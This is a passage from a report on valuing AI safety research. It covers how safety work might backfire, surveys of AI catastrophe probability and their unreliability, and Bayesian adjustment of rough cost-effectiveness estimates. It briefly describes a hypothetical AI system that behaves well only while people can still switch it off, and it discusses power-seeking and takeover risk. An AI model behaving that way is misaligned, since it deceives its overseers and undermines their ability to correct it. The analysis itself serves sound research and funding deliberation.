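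They presented the results as a starting point for discussion and described their assumptions as first-pass guesses. They also found that a programme's value could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics are relevant. The results also depend heavily on the 20% yearly discount, which makes one research year today worth six in eight years' time. For someone who thinks research gets 20% more valuable each year, because future systems will be easier to learn from, a research year today is worth only 0.23 of one in eight years' time.

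The comparisons between similar programmes are more reliable than the totals. Changing the discount rate moves all the student programmes in the same direction, and the Atlas Fellowship does badly mainly because it costs so much per student. These comparisons can help an organisation decide which course to run, but they can't help a donor choose between the programmes and malaria nets, because nobody has converted a QARY into basis points of existential risk. The examples also don't count any research as harmful, since the least relevant topics score zero.

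### How safety research could raise the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in a comment on Hassan's post that a career in AI will obviously matter more than anything else a person does. He added, "It's having the sign end up positive that is the hard part," meaning that it is hard to make the work help rather than harm. He thinks hardly any work ends up neutral, because worthless research takes attention away from better research, and researchers who exaggerate their results encourage a false belief that somebody has the problem under control.

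Dickens thought the possibility of harm was the biggest thing missing from the model. He believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to turn into products, which sped up its development. He also thinks, with less confidence, that research on making today's models behave well may take people away from work that would still apply to much more capable ones.

In the argument about products, companies want AI that does what customers ask. Nobody would buy a household robot that sometimes injured children, so research that stopped the injuries would put the robot on the market. That is good if the same research also prevents catastrophes. But a catastrophe might have a different cause, such as a system that behaves well only while people can still switch it off. The research would then have removed the small accidents that warned people and helped to sell a machine that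 was still dangerous. If failures differ only in degree, however, research that makes accidents rarer or milder probably makes catastrophes less likely too.

Hassan's inputs give a rough idea of how much acceleration it would take to cancel a junior researcher's contribution. The junior adds 1.7 researcher-years of work, which a field of 1,100 people does in about 14 hours. If the junior's work brought AGI forward by more than that, the field would lose more research time than it gained. If 100,000 people are developing AI and progress is proportional to their number, the same 1.7 years spent directly on making AI more capable would bring AGI forward by only nine minutes. Most safety research would therefore have to speed up AI far more than the same amount of capabilities work to do net harm this way. The danger comes from rare techniques that suddenly make AI much more useful, a few of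 which could outweigh a great deal of ordinary work.

Safety work can also do harm by drawing attention to AI. By telling people that AI might become powerful enough to end the world, safety advocates may have persuaded some of them to build it. NunoSempere notes that the rationality community, an online movement where many early worries about AI took shape, was involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The success of these companies then attracted less scrupulous imitators.

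NunoSempere considers three replies. Donors could fund only work that seems safe, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, although even this work draws attention to AI's importance. They could accept that some grants will do harm and lower their estimates accordingly. Or they could argue that everyone has noticed AI by now, so any harm from publicity has already happened. The third reply is convincing for a grant made today, because investors already know that AI matters. But it doesn't answer Dickens, since a new technique can still make the next product easier to sell.

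A poor research project does harm by crowding out a better one, so the harm can be large only if some safety research is very valuable. Crowding out is therefore a reason to choose projects carefully, and Dickens recommends theoretical work that companies can't use directly. Companies are also unlikely to pay for such work themselves, so a donor who funds it probably adds more to the total amount of safety research.

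Some people say the field should continue while its effect remains in doubt, because stopping a research programme is easier than starting one. Others reply that stopping is very hard once people earn their living from the research, especially when only they are qualified to judge it. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take a middle position. They describe four problems that could cause alignment work to increase large-scale risks, suggest a remedy for each, and advise governments to specifically support alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

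### Putting a sign in the calculation

If a career has a probability p of doing harm, and the harm would be s times as large as the benefit if things go well, its expected effect is the estimate from a benefits-only model multiplied by [(1 − p) − p × s].

| Chance of harm | Harm 30% as large as the benefit | Harm as large as the benefit | Harm twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 80% | 70% |
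| 30% | 61% | 40% | 10% |
| 40% | 48% | 20% | −20% |

When Dickens raised the problem, Hassan suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of research lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. This is a minor correction, which leaves 80% of the value, as shown in the top row. But a 30% chance of equally large harm would remove 60% of the value, and a 30% chance of harm twice as large would remove 90%.

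Losses of this size can change a decision. On Hassan's uncorrected inputs, a junior researcher saves people now alive for about $2,400 each. If only 40% of the benefit remains, the cost rises to $6,100 each, more than GiveWell's charities spend to save a life. With the corrected 25% risk, the researcher would still save lives for far less than those charities do. But a future of 10^24 people multiplies the harm as much as the good, so someone who thinks a project is slightly more likely to end the world than to save it should object to it more strongly the larger the future they expect.

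Nobody has good evidence for p or s. Dickens didn't think adding them to the spreadsheet was the most useful response. He told Hassan that people shouldn't start a career in AI safety until they can explain why past safety work did harm and how they will avoid doing the same. That advice is sensible even for someone who disagrees with him about the past, because a person's choice of project can change the odds much more than further thought about the average can. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can give meaningful odds on whether such long-run effects are good or bad, a problem called cluelessness.

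### A model that allows for harm

Rethink Priorities included the chance of harm in its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a 2023 online tool for comparing global health, animal welfare and existential risk projects. The tool simulates each project 150,000 times. Each run randomly sets whether the project works, does nothing or backfires, how long humanity lasts, and how quickly it spreads into space.

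By default, a multibillion-dollar project against AI misalignment has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers extinction risk and a 30% chance that it raises it, by 30% as much as a success would have lowered it. For each percentage point that a success would remove, the project therefore removes on average

**0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.0165 percentage points**

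The term in brackets is 0.61, which matches the table's entry for a 30% chance of harm that is 30% as large as the benefit. The smaller AI project in the tool has a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, the same 70% chance that the effect is good.

NunoSempere used these defaults to estimate a cost of $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but the correct figure is $133 million to $333 million. Reading the 0.6% reduction in risk as 60% would give $1.3 million to $3.3 million, so a misplaced decimal point may explain most of the error. A reader of the model's announcement also noticed that NunoSempere's earlier calculation of the 0.6 points had left out the chance that the work backfires. Including it raises the cost by at least another 15%.

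NunoSempere objected to the model's defaults, arguing that $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3% chance of success. Derek Shiller, who worked on the model, replied that money may not decide the outcome. The project matters only if aligning AI is too hard for anyone to manage without the extra money, but not so hard that no sum would be enough. Even then, companies and governments have to adopt the solution. Shiller also told users to put very little trust in the defaults. The team had hoped to base them on the best evidence and expert opinion, but couldn't agree on the values.

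The tool's results are even less stable than its inputs. In one user's list, the large AI project averted 1,611 years of lost healthy life per $1,000, while in another user's list it averted 154. GiveWell's standard for funding scored 21 in both. The tool may have changed between the two runs, but large swings are normal. When users allow for a long future, the average over 150,000 simulations can be positive on one run and negative on the next.

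This happens because the project makes a difference in so few simulations, perhaps one in 100,000 by one commenter's guess. A full run would therefore contain one or two such cases, or none. If the most extreme case is one in which the project backfired and humanity would otherwise have spread across the galaxy, the whole average is negative. The average settles down after billions of simulations, but a real project happens only once. The result of 154 fell as low as −56 under the various kinds of risk aversion that the tool offers. Mo Putera, commenting on Hassan's post, concluded that anyone with some aversion to risk should prioritize finding out whether a project helps or harms.

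The tool draws each input independently, so it assumes that the chance of a project backfiring is unrelated to how fast people later settle space. Running more simulations can't correct the estimate if that assumption is wrong. Rethink Priorities warns that if the two rise together, the expected value of the work could be massively negative. Very rapid progress in AI, for example, might make safety research more likely to backfire and also speed up space settlement. The value at stake would then be largest in the cases where the research does harm.

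## How far probabilities of AI catastrophe can be trusted

Every estimate of what AI safety money achieves assumes a probability of catastrophe, even if nobody writes it down. If a grant removes a fixed share of the risk, doubling that probability doubles the grant's estimated value. Greaves and MacAskill used 0.1%, Ord puts the risk from AI at about 10%, and Samotsvety put it at 25%. These figures are all judgements, often about different events.

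### The newest forecasts

The most recent large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, the organisers asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

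Each number assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is a forecast for the actual world. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70% would end up at about 4.4%. A disaster that killed 900 million people would count as a catastrophe, so a donor also can't multiply these figures by 8 billion deaths. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave extinction a 3% chance and a catastrophe of this size 12%. If that one-to-four ratio still holds, the new figures correspond to an extinction risk of 0.5% or 2.5%.

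People who work on existential risk give higher numbers. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a summit on the subject in February 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so these figures also cover pandemics and nuclear war. They also include disempowerment without extinction, and one respondent put extinction itself below 10%. Most people who go to such a summit have already decided that the risk is high, so the 25% median is weak evidence of the actual risk.

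Other surveys use a much lower threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. Losses of $100 billion, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, were enough to count as catastrophic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* set the threshold at 10 million deaths, and 40% of respondents gave that at least a 5% chance. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

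### Where the older figures came from

The figures that donors quote most often are older. The 0.38% and 3% come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars) and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

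The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, or 15% of those the organisers contacted in 2023. Most of them answered one of three questions about the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% for such an outcome caused by "future AI advances", but 10% for one caused by human inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways those advances could lead to disaster. Different people saw the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that the answers depended partly on the wording. The median was also 5% for the third version, which added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

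Framing can change estimates far more than that. In a related study that the survey cites, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Seeing examples of other very unlikely events lowered their estimates.

Samotsvety's 25% combines forecasts made by 11 people in 2022. The group dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest, using the geometric mean of the odds. For the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining, the figure was 14%.

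| Who answered | When | Event | Central answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts on the panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | – |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% | 5–95% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | 0–70% (middle 90%) |
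| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.25–12% (middle half) |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | About 0–1% (middle half) |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% | 3–91.5% |

The researchers' median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. A donor who uses the mean will value the same grant about three times as highly as one who uses the median.

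### The case against using them

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Induction estimates a risk by counting past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. No past event resembles the creation of machines that can overpower humanity, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that nothing can be learned about it from stand-ins such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several stand-ins. One used humans as the precedent for the share of resources that a newly superintelligent species takes. That share ranges from less than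 one in ten billion to 50%, depending on whether one counts land, biomass, the decline of wildlife or something else. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 5.99% and the geometric mean is 0.0141%, so even within one reference class, the method of averaging can change the result by a factor of about 400.

Deducing the probability of a catastrophe requires a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much dust a large one would throw up. There is no comparable theory for AI. Perhaps the closest is the argument that capable AI systems will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that money would help with most of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank. He examines the leading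 informal argument and a leading mathematical theorem and finds that neither establishes that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. This leaves the danger unproven but does little to show that AI is safe. Part of his case is that a chatbot gave sensible answers to hypothetical questions, which is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do.

That leaves personal judgement, which people usually trust when the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a record is almost no evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better, using the scoring rule that is more sensitive to overestimates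 of rare events.

This example overstates how many questions are needed. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. But nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about events that resemble an existential catastrophe, so the objection still applies to AI.

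Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Similarly, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose such a bias in election forecasts, but nothing corrects it in forecasts of extinction from AI.

Their conclusion is about governments, which must justify restrictions to citizens who disagree. They accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, a group that includes donors. A foundation doesn't have to prove its case to the public before it pays for research, but it still needs to know whether its probability is meaningful, and their argument on that point applies fully to foundations.

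One reader of the essay added that a forecast of 5% already includes whatever safety work the forecaster expects other people to do. A donor needs to know the difference between the risk with a grant and the risk without it. For AI, the risk without the grant is unclear because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

### Replies

Hickman (2024), a product manager at the prediction site Metaculus, answers Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues, among other things, that probabilities let others track who is usually right about AI progress.

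The 2022 tournament now gives some evidence of forecasters' accuracy. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given it 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

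So Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters, if one must use such numbers, looks weaker than it did in 2024. But the results don't support the experts' 3% either. Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so a donor who listened only to the best forecasters would have no clear reason to raise or lower their estimate of that risk.

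A stronger reply is that refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid using one. Suppose that a $10 million grant would remove one ten-thousandth of whatever AI extinction risk exists. Spent on malaria nets at $5,000 a life, the money would save 2,000 people. The grant does better if

**risk × 0.0001 × 8 billion > 2,000**

which means a risk above 0.25%. A donor who accepts the other figures and buys nets is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whatever they say about unknowable probabilities. The same goes for governments. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

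This changes how reliable the estimates have to be, though it doesn't make any of them more reliable. Anyone whose estimate lies between 1% and 25% would make the same choice here. However, a donor who refuses to fund the grant may only doubt the one ten-thousandth figure.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends invented numbers more broadly in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), arguing that a sound calculation with rough numbers can be more accurate than an intuition about the final answer. His example is a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women get a false alarm, then a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Most doctors guess around 80%. A doctor who misremembered the 1% as 2% but calculated correctly would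 get about 15%, which is much closer to the right answer.

The defence works best when the formula is right and the inputs are off by a factor of two. For AI, the estimates of 0.38% and 25% differ by a factor of 66, and the formula may leave out something important, such as the chance that the research does harm. Writing the numbers down is still useful because it lets other people find mistakes, as the Samotsvety member found Hassan's. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities to one-off events, and say they largely agree with Alexander about that, but they think the evidence in this case is too poor.

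### False precision, and why it persuades

False precision is reporting a number more exactly than the evidence supports. The figure "0.38%" is the median of a list of guesses, though it looks like a measurement. Another group or a differently worded question could easily have produced 0.1% or 1%. Rounding 0.38% to "under 1%" removes the spurious digits but still doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed.

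The economist Charles Manski studies the same habit in government. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), he uses "incredible certitude" to describe exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. His standard example is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for what a complicated bill will do to the deficit over ten years. Everyone involved knows that the figure is uncertain, but a legislator can use one number in a debate and doesn't know what to do with a wide range. Manski retells a story in which an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson said that ranges were for cattle and asked for a number. Analysts who expect people to ignore a range leave it out.

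A spreadsheet also requires a single figure for the probability of catastrophe. People interpret such figures differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would set the threshold for optimism about a thousand times lower.

### How repetition adds authority

An information cascade occurs when people adopt others' conclusions instead of working out their own, so that agreement grows without new evidence. Zhang warned against building on his off-the-cuff price for a basis point because he feared such a cascade. NunoSempere mentions an unpublished document in which Thomas Kwa estimates the value of "everything in EA", using prices derived from Zhang's. Anyone who saw both might have taken Kwa's prices as independent support for Zhang's.

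Probabilities of catastrophe spread in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, supports its claim of a "broad consensus" with the finding that 38% of surveyed researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The percentage is correct, but the other 62% gave less than 10%, and wide disagreement was one of the survey's main findings. A published estimate may also have influenced the tournament's forecasts. The background material mentioned Ord's 10%, and one participant suspected that others had treated this as the highest respectable answer and stayed below it.

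Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the researchers' survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written, and that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. A donor who checks an estimate by asking several chatbots will probably learn very little, because most of them are likely to give the same answer of about 10%.

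### A wrong number and a hidden disagreement

People who distrust these probabilities often conflate two complaints. One is that the number is wrong and should be replaced with a better one, such as 25% instead of Hassan's 0.75%. The other is that any single number hides how much informed people disagree, and a more accurate average would still hide it.

The disagreement is also unlikely to go away soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptical and worried forecasters looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. The median pair started 22.7 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe from AI. One of the best questions they found should narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

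Averaging experts' estimates of the risk can mislead even a donor who maximises expected value, because people who disagree about the risk often disagree about the remedy too. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 30% but thinks the problem is so hard that a grant would remove only one ten-thousandth of that risk, or 0.3 basis points. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks the grant would remove a thousandth of it, or 0.1 basis points. A donor who trusts them equally should expect a reduction of 0.2 basis points. Averaging the two risks, averaging the two effects and then multiplying gives 0.85, which is more than four times as much and far above either expert's estimate. Multiplying each expert's own figures before averaging avoids this error. Some philosophers go further and would replace the single probability with a range.

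## Adjusting a rough estimate with a prior

A donor who can get only rough figures for AI risk still has to decide how much those figures should change their mind. In a 2011 essay on the GiveWell blog, Holden Karnofsky proposed starting with a prior, a view of how much good such donations usually do, and adjusting it only as far as the new estimate's reliability justifies. A rough estimate that a grant does a thousand times more good than usual may then barely change the donor's view. The size of the change depends on the shape of the prior, and Karnofsky's critics mostly focused on that shape.

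### Restaurants and beers

Karnofsky's simplest example compares a new restaurant with 3 online reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The new one ranks higher by raw average, but most people would pick the older one, because three reviews could well come from customers who were easy to please.

The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate had published a formula for this problem. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at 3.66, the average score on the site, and then averages them with the real ones. The same rule gives the restaurants these scores:

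- New restaurant: (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = **3.97**
- Older restaurant: (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = **4.70**

The ten imaginary reviews are the prior. The site gave no reason for choosing ten instead of one or a hundred, and Karnofsky believed its rankings had changed dramatically when it chose a smaller number. For the two restaurants, the choice hardly matters, because the older one ranks higher unless the prior counts for less than about 0.7 of a review.

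*Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, applies the idea to disasters. Astronomers have good evidence for the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth this century, so we should accept their figure with little adjustment, but a rough guess that a future technology will destroy the world should barely change our prior belief.

### Amodei's formula

Estimates of a charity's value don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of their likely error instead. He asked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, to work out the mathematics for a prior and an error that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The adjusted mean is the average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). If the prior has standard deviation p and the error has standard deviation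 e, then

**adjusted mean = (prior mean / p² + estimate / e²) / (1/p² + 1/e²)**

Karnofsky's charts use a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10:

- With an error of 1, the adjusted mean is (0 + 10) / (1 + 1) = **5**.
- With an error of 10, it is (0 + 10/100) / (1 + 1/100) = 0.1 / 1.01, or about **0.1**.

The second donor has heard the same claim as the first but barely moves from their prior. Ten independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, would raise the adjusted mean to about 0.9, and a hundred would raise it to 5. The answers to Zhang's question about the price of a basis point were not independent.

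Karnofsky then considered an estimate so rough that its error is as large as the estimate itself. Replacing both the estimate and the error with X gives

**adjusted mean = (X / X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)**

The adjusted estimate is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Above X = 1, it falls as X grows. An estimate of X with an error of X is only about 1.65 times as likely to come from a true value of X as from a true value of zero, however large X is. The prior probability of X falls extremely fast as X grows, so this weak evidence soon has almost no effect.

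### The trouble with a flat discount

Many people who use rough estimates know the estimates are too optimistic and multiply them by 10% or 1% to correct for this. In the most cautious-sounding version, they argue that even if the analysis is 99.99% likely to be worthless, a ten-thousandth of an enormous number is still enormous. Karnofsky thought a fixed percentage was the wrong kind of correction, because the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is, how confident the prior is and how far apart the two are.

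With his normal prior, the flat discount and the formula agree only at X = 100, where both give about 0.01. At X = 10, the flat discount gives a value about a hundred times too low. At X = 1 million, it gives 100, while the formula gives one millionth. Anyone can also overcome a flat discount by naming a bigger number. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger does this by demanding a few dollars and claiming that an unimaginable number of lives depend on it.

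### The same calculation in orders of magnitude

The bell curve is an odd choice for modeling charities, since some are hundreds of times better than others. Karnofsky said his argument also works with log-normal distributions, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a typical project has a value of 1, with a spread of one order of magnitude. Someone estimates that a particular project is worth 1,000, or three orders of magnitude above typical, and the estimate has a spread of two. The adjustment goes as follows:

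1. The prior gets a weight of 1/1² = 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/2² = 0.25.
2. The adjusted value is 3 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.6 orders of magnitude above typical. The median is therefore 10^0.6, or about **4**.
3. The remaining variance is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median, in this case about **33**.

Before the estimate, the project's value had a median of 1 and a mean of about 14. An estimate of 1,000 should therefore raise its expected value to a little more than twice that mean. This large discount supports Karnofsky's view that nobody should take such estimates literally.

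His stranger result, that a larger claim can have a smaller adjusted value, doesn't carry over to this version, where a claim ten times larger has an adjusted value about 1.6 times larger. His formula, X/(X² + 1), came from assuming an error proportional to the estimate, and such an error spans the same number of orders of magnitude for every claim. The reversal returns only if the errors in larger claims span more orders of magnitude. For example, a claim of 1,000 with a spread of three orders of magnitude has an adjusted mean of 22, while a claim of 10 billion with a spread of ten has an adjusted mean of 17. Estimates that count future people fit this pattern, since Greaves and MacAskill's figures for future lives run from 10^14 to 10^24. Estimates that count only people alive today are much less uncertain.

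The calculation also depends on what "unbiased" means. Karnofsky meant that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, which makes 1,000 a median. Statisticians usually mean that the errors average out. Guy Srinivasan, a reader of the GiveWell post, noticed that Amodei's note seemed to assume both, which is impossible for log-normal errors. Under the statisticians' definition, the adjusted mean in the example would be about 280 instead of 33. But if a method has a spread of two orders of magnitude, its errors could average out only if its typical estimate were 40,000 times too low, and nobody thinks AI safety estimates err in that direction. *There's no such thing as unbiased estimation* (2015), on a statistics blog, argues more generally that real estimates are never unbiased.

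### How sceptical a normal prior is

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the chart with an estimate of 10 and an error of 1, in a comment on a copy of the GiveWell post on the forum Less Wrong. If the prior and the estimate were both right, a gap that large between them would occur about once in a trillion times, so anyone who sees one should suspect the model instead of accepting the combined estimate of 5. His objection doesn't apply to the case with an error of 10, where an estimate of 10 is unsurprising.

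Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) criticises the prior itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk and so had an interest in the answer, paid for the post. Kaas points out that under Karnofsky's normal prior, a value ten standard deviations out is about 10^22 times less likely than a value of zero. He asks readers to imagine a magic coin that always lands heads if people today can save an astronomically large future, and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to believe that they can after a few dozen heads in a row. A donor who started with odds of 10^22 to one against would need more than 70 to reach even odds.

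Normal priors have also failed in the past. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman as observing that vaccines in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A normal distribution makes such outliers very rare, with only one charity in tens of thousands at least four standard deviations above the median and one in hundreds of billions at least seven above. Shulman also argued that denying that any charity can be hugely cost-effective leads to an absurd conclusion. No charity could then cheaply protect a long future, so humanity must be doomed to a short or cramped one.

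Karnofsky answered in the comments that humanity's survival might depend on many ordinary actions, with no single charity making much difference. The philosopher Nick Beckstead had made the related point there that saving a child's life also affects later centuries, and that counting those effects may make the gap between malaria nets and AI safety much smaller than it looks. Both replies weaken Shulman's reductio without justifying the bell curve. Karnofsky didn't insist on the bell curve, but he wrote that all models are simplifications and that nobody had proposed a better one that led to different conclusions.

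He also said that he had only ever meant his argument to rule out existential risk charities with no strong case beyond the size of the stakes.

### Ord's objection, and a prior with a thicker tail

Toby Ord commented on the original post on behalf of Giving What We Can, the group Crouch had represented in the deworming dispute. He agreed that people should adjust their estimates. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next, because the average is 100 and some of the 150 was luck. Ord said his group already made such adjustments informally and published raw figures because it had no others.

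Karnofsky doubted that he and Crouch agreed. Crouch had written that uncertainty counts against a charity only if the donor is risk-averse or the errors are asymmetrical. Under Amodei's formula, it also counts when the donor is risk-neutral and the errors are symmetrical, because the rougher an estimate is, the closer the adjusted estimate stays to the prior.

Ord then said that for some cases, including catastrophes that could destroy the Earth, the right prior is neither normal nor log-normal. He thought the reasons were too far off topic to set out, but he gave some for health programmes. A few programmes do harm, and a few save more money than they cost, which makes their value per dollar infinite. Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior was more reasonable than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it.

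Part of it does. The main alternative is a power law, in which the chance that a project's value exceeds x is proportional to x^−a. The larger the exponent a, the rarer the very good projects. *On Priors*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names this and the log-normal as the two most reasonable shapes for the value of charitable projects. The derivation that follows is this report's own. It uses natural logarithms and assumes log-normal errors with variance s²:

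1. Let t be the logarithm of the true value. Under a power law, its prior density is proportional to e^(−at).
2. Let m be the logarithm of the estimate. The probability of getting this estimate is proportional to e^(−(m − t)²/2s²).
3. Multiplying the two and completing the square gives a bell curve for t with variance s², centred on **m − a × s²**.

The log of the estimate therefore falls by a × s² whatever its size, as long as the result stays well above the smallest value that the prior allows. On the ordinary scale, the median is the estimate times e^(−as²) and the mean is the estimate times e^(−(a − ½)s²). The discount is constant because a power law makes each further factor of ten equally hard to believe, whereas a log-normal prior makes each one harder to believe than the last.

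The table compares the adjusted means when the exponent is 1.5 and the error has a spread of one order of magnitude. The log-normal prior has the same spread, and the normal column uses X/(X² + 1).

| Estimate | Flat 99.99% discount | Normal prior | Log-normal prior | Power-law prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.000001 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 10^−9 | 120,000 | 5 million |
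| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10^−12 | 3.8 million | 5 billion |

(The unit is one standard deviation of the normal prior, the median of the log-normal or the smallest value under the power law.)

Under a power-law prior, the right adjustment is to divide every estimate by the same factor. Karnofsky rejected this kind of flat discount, though the correct factor here is 200, not 10,000. He had argued that most power laws would support his conclusions, provided that the chance of an impact above X falls faster than X rises. An exponent of 1.5 meets that condition, but enormous estimates are still large after the discount.

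But the factor grows quickly with the error. If the spread increases from one order of magnitude to two, the factor rises from 200 to about 1.6 billion. A power-law prior keeps a donor from dismissing a claim because of its size, but it discounts rough estimates even more severely than Karnofsky's formula did. The result also depends on the errors being log-normal. A comment on the forum copy of *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* points out that nobody knows how errors in such estimates are distributed, and that people sometimes assume they are log-normal without a good reason.

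### Whose average?

A prior needs a reference class, and Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't say which class was right. The prior for a deworming charity could be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of all altruistic spending, and nobody has measured any of these.

David Barry, another reader of the GiveWell post, showed how much the adjustment depends on the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis (a disease caused by parasitic worms) and assumed that it described the top 5% of charities doing that work. If the middle 95% of those charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one order of magnitude, the figure is $260. Barry thought that different assumptions about the spread explained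 much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can.

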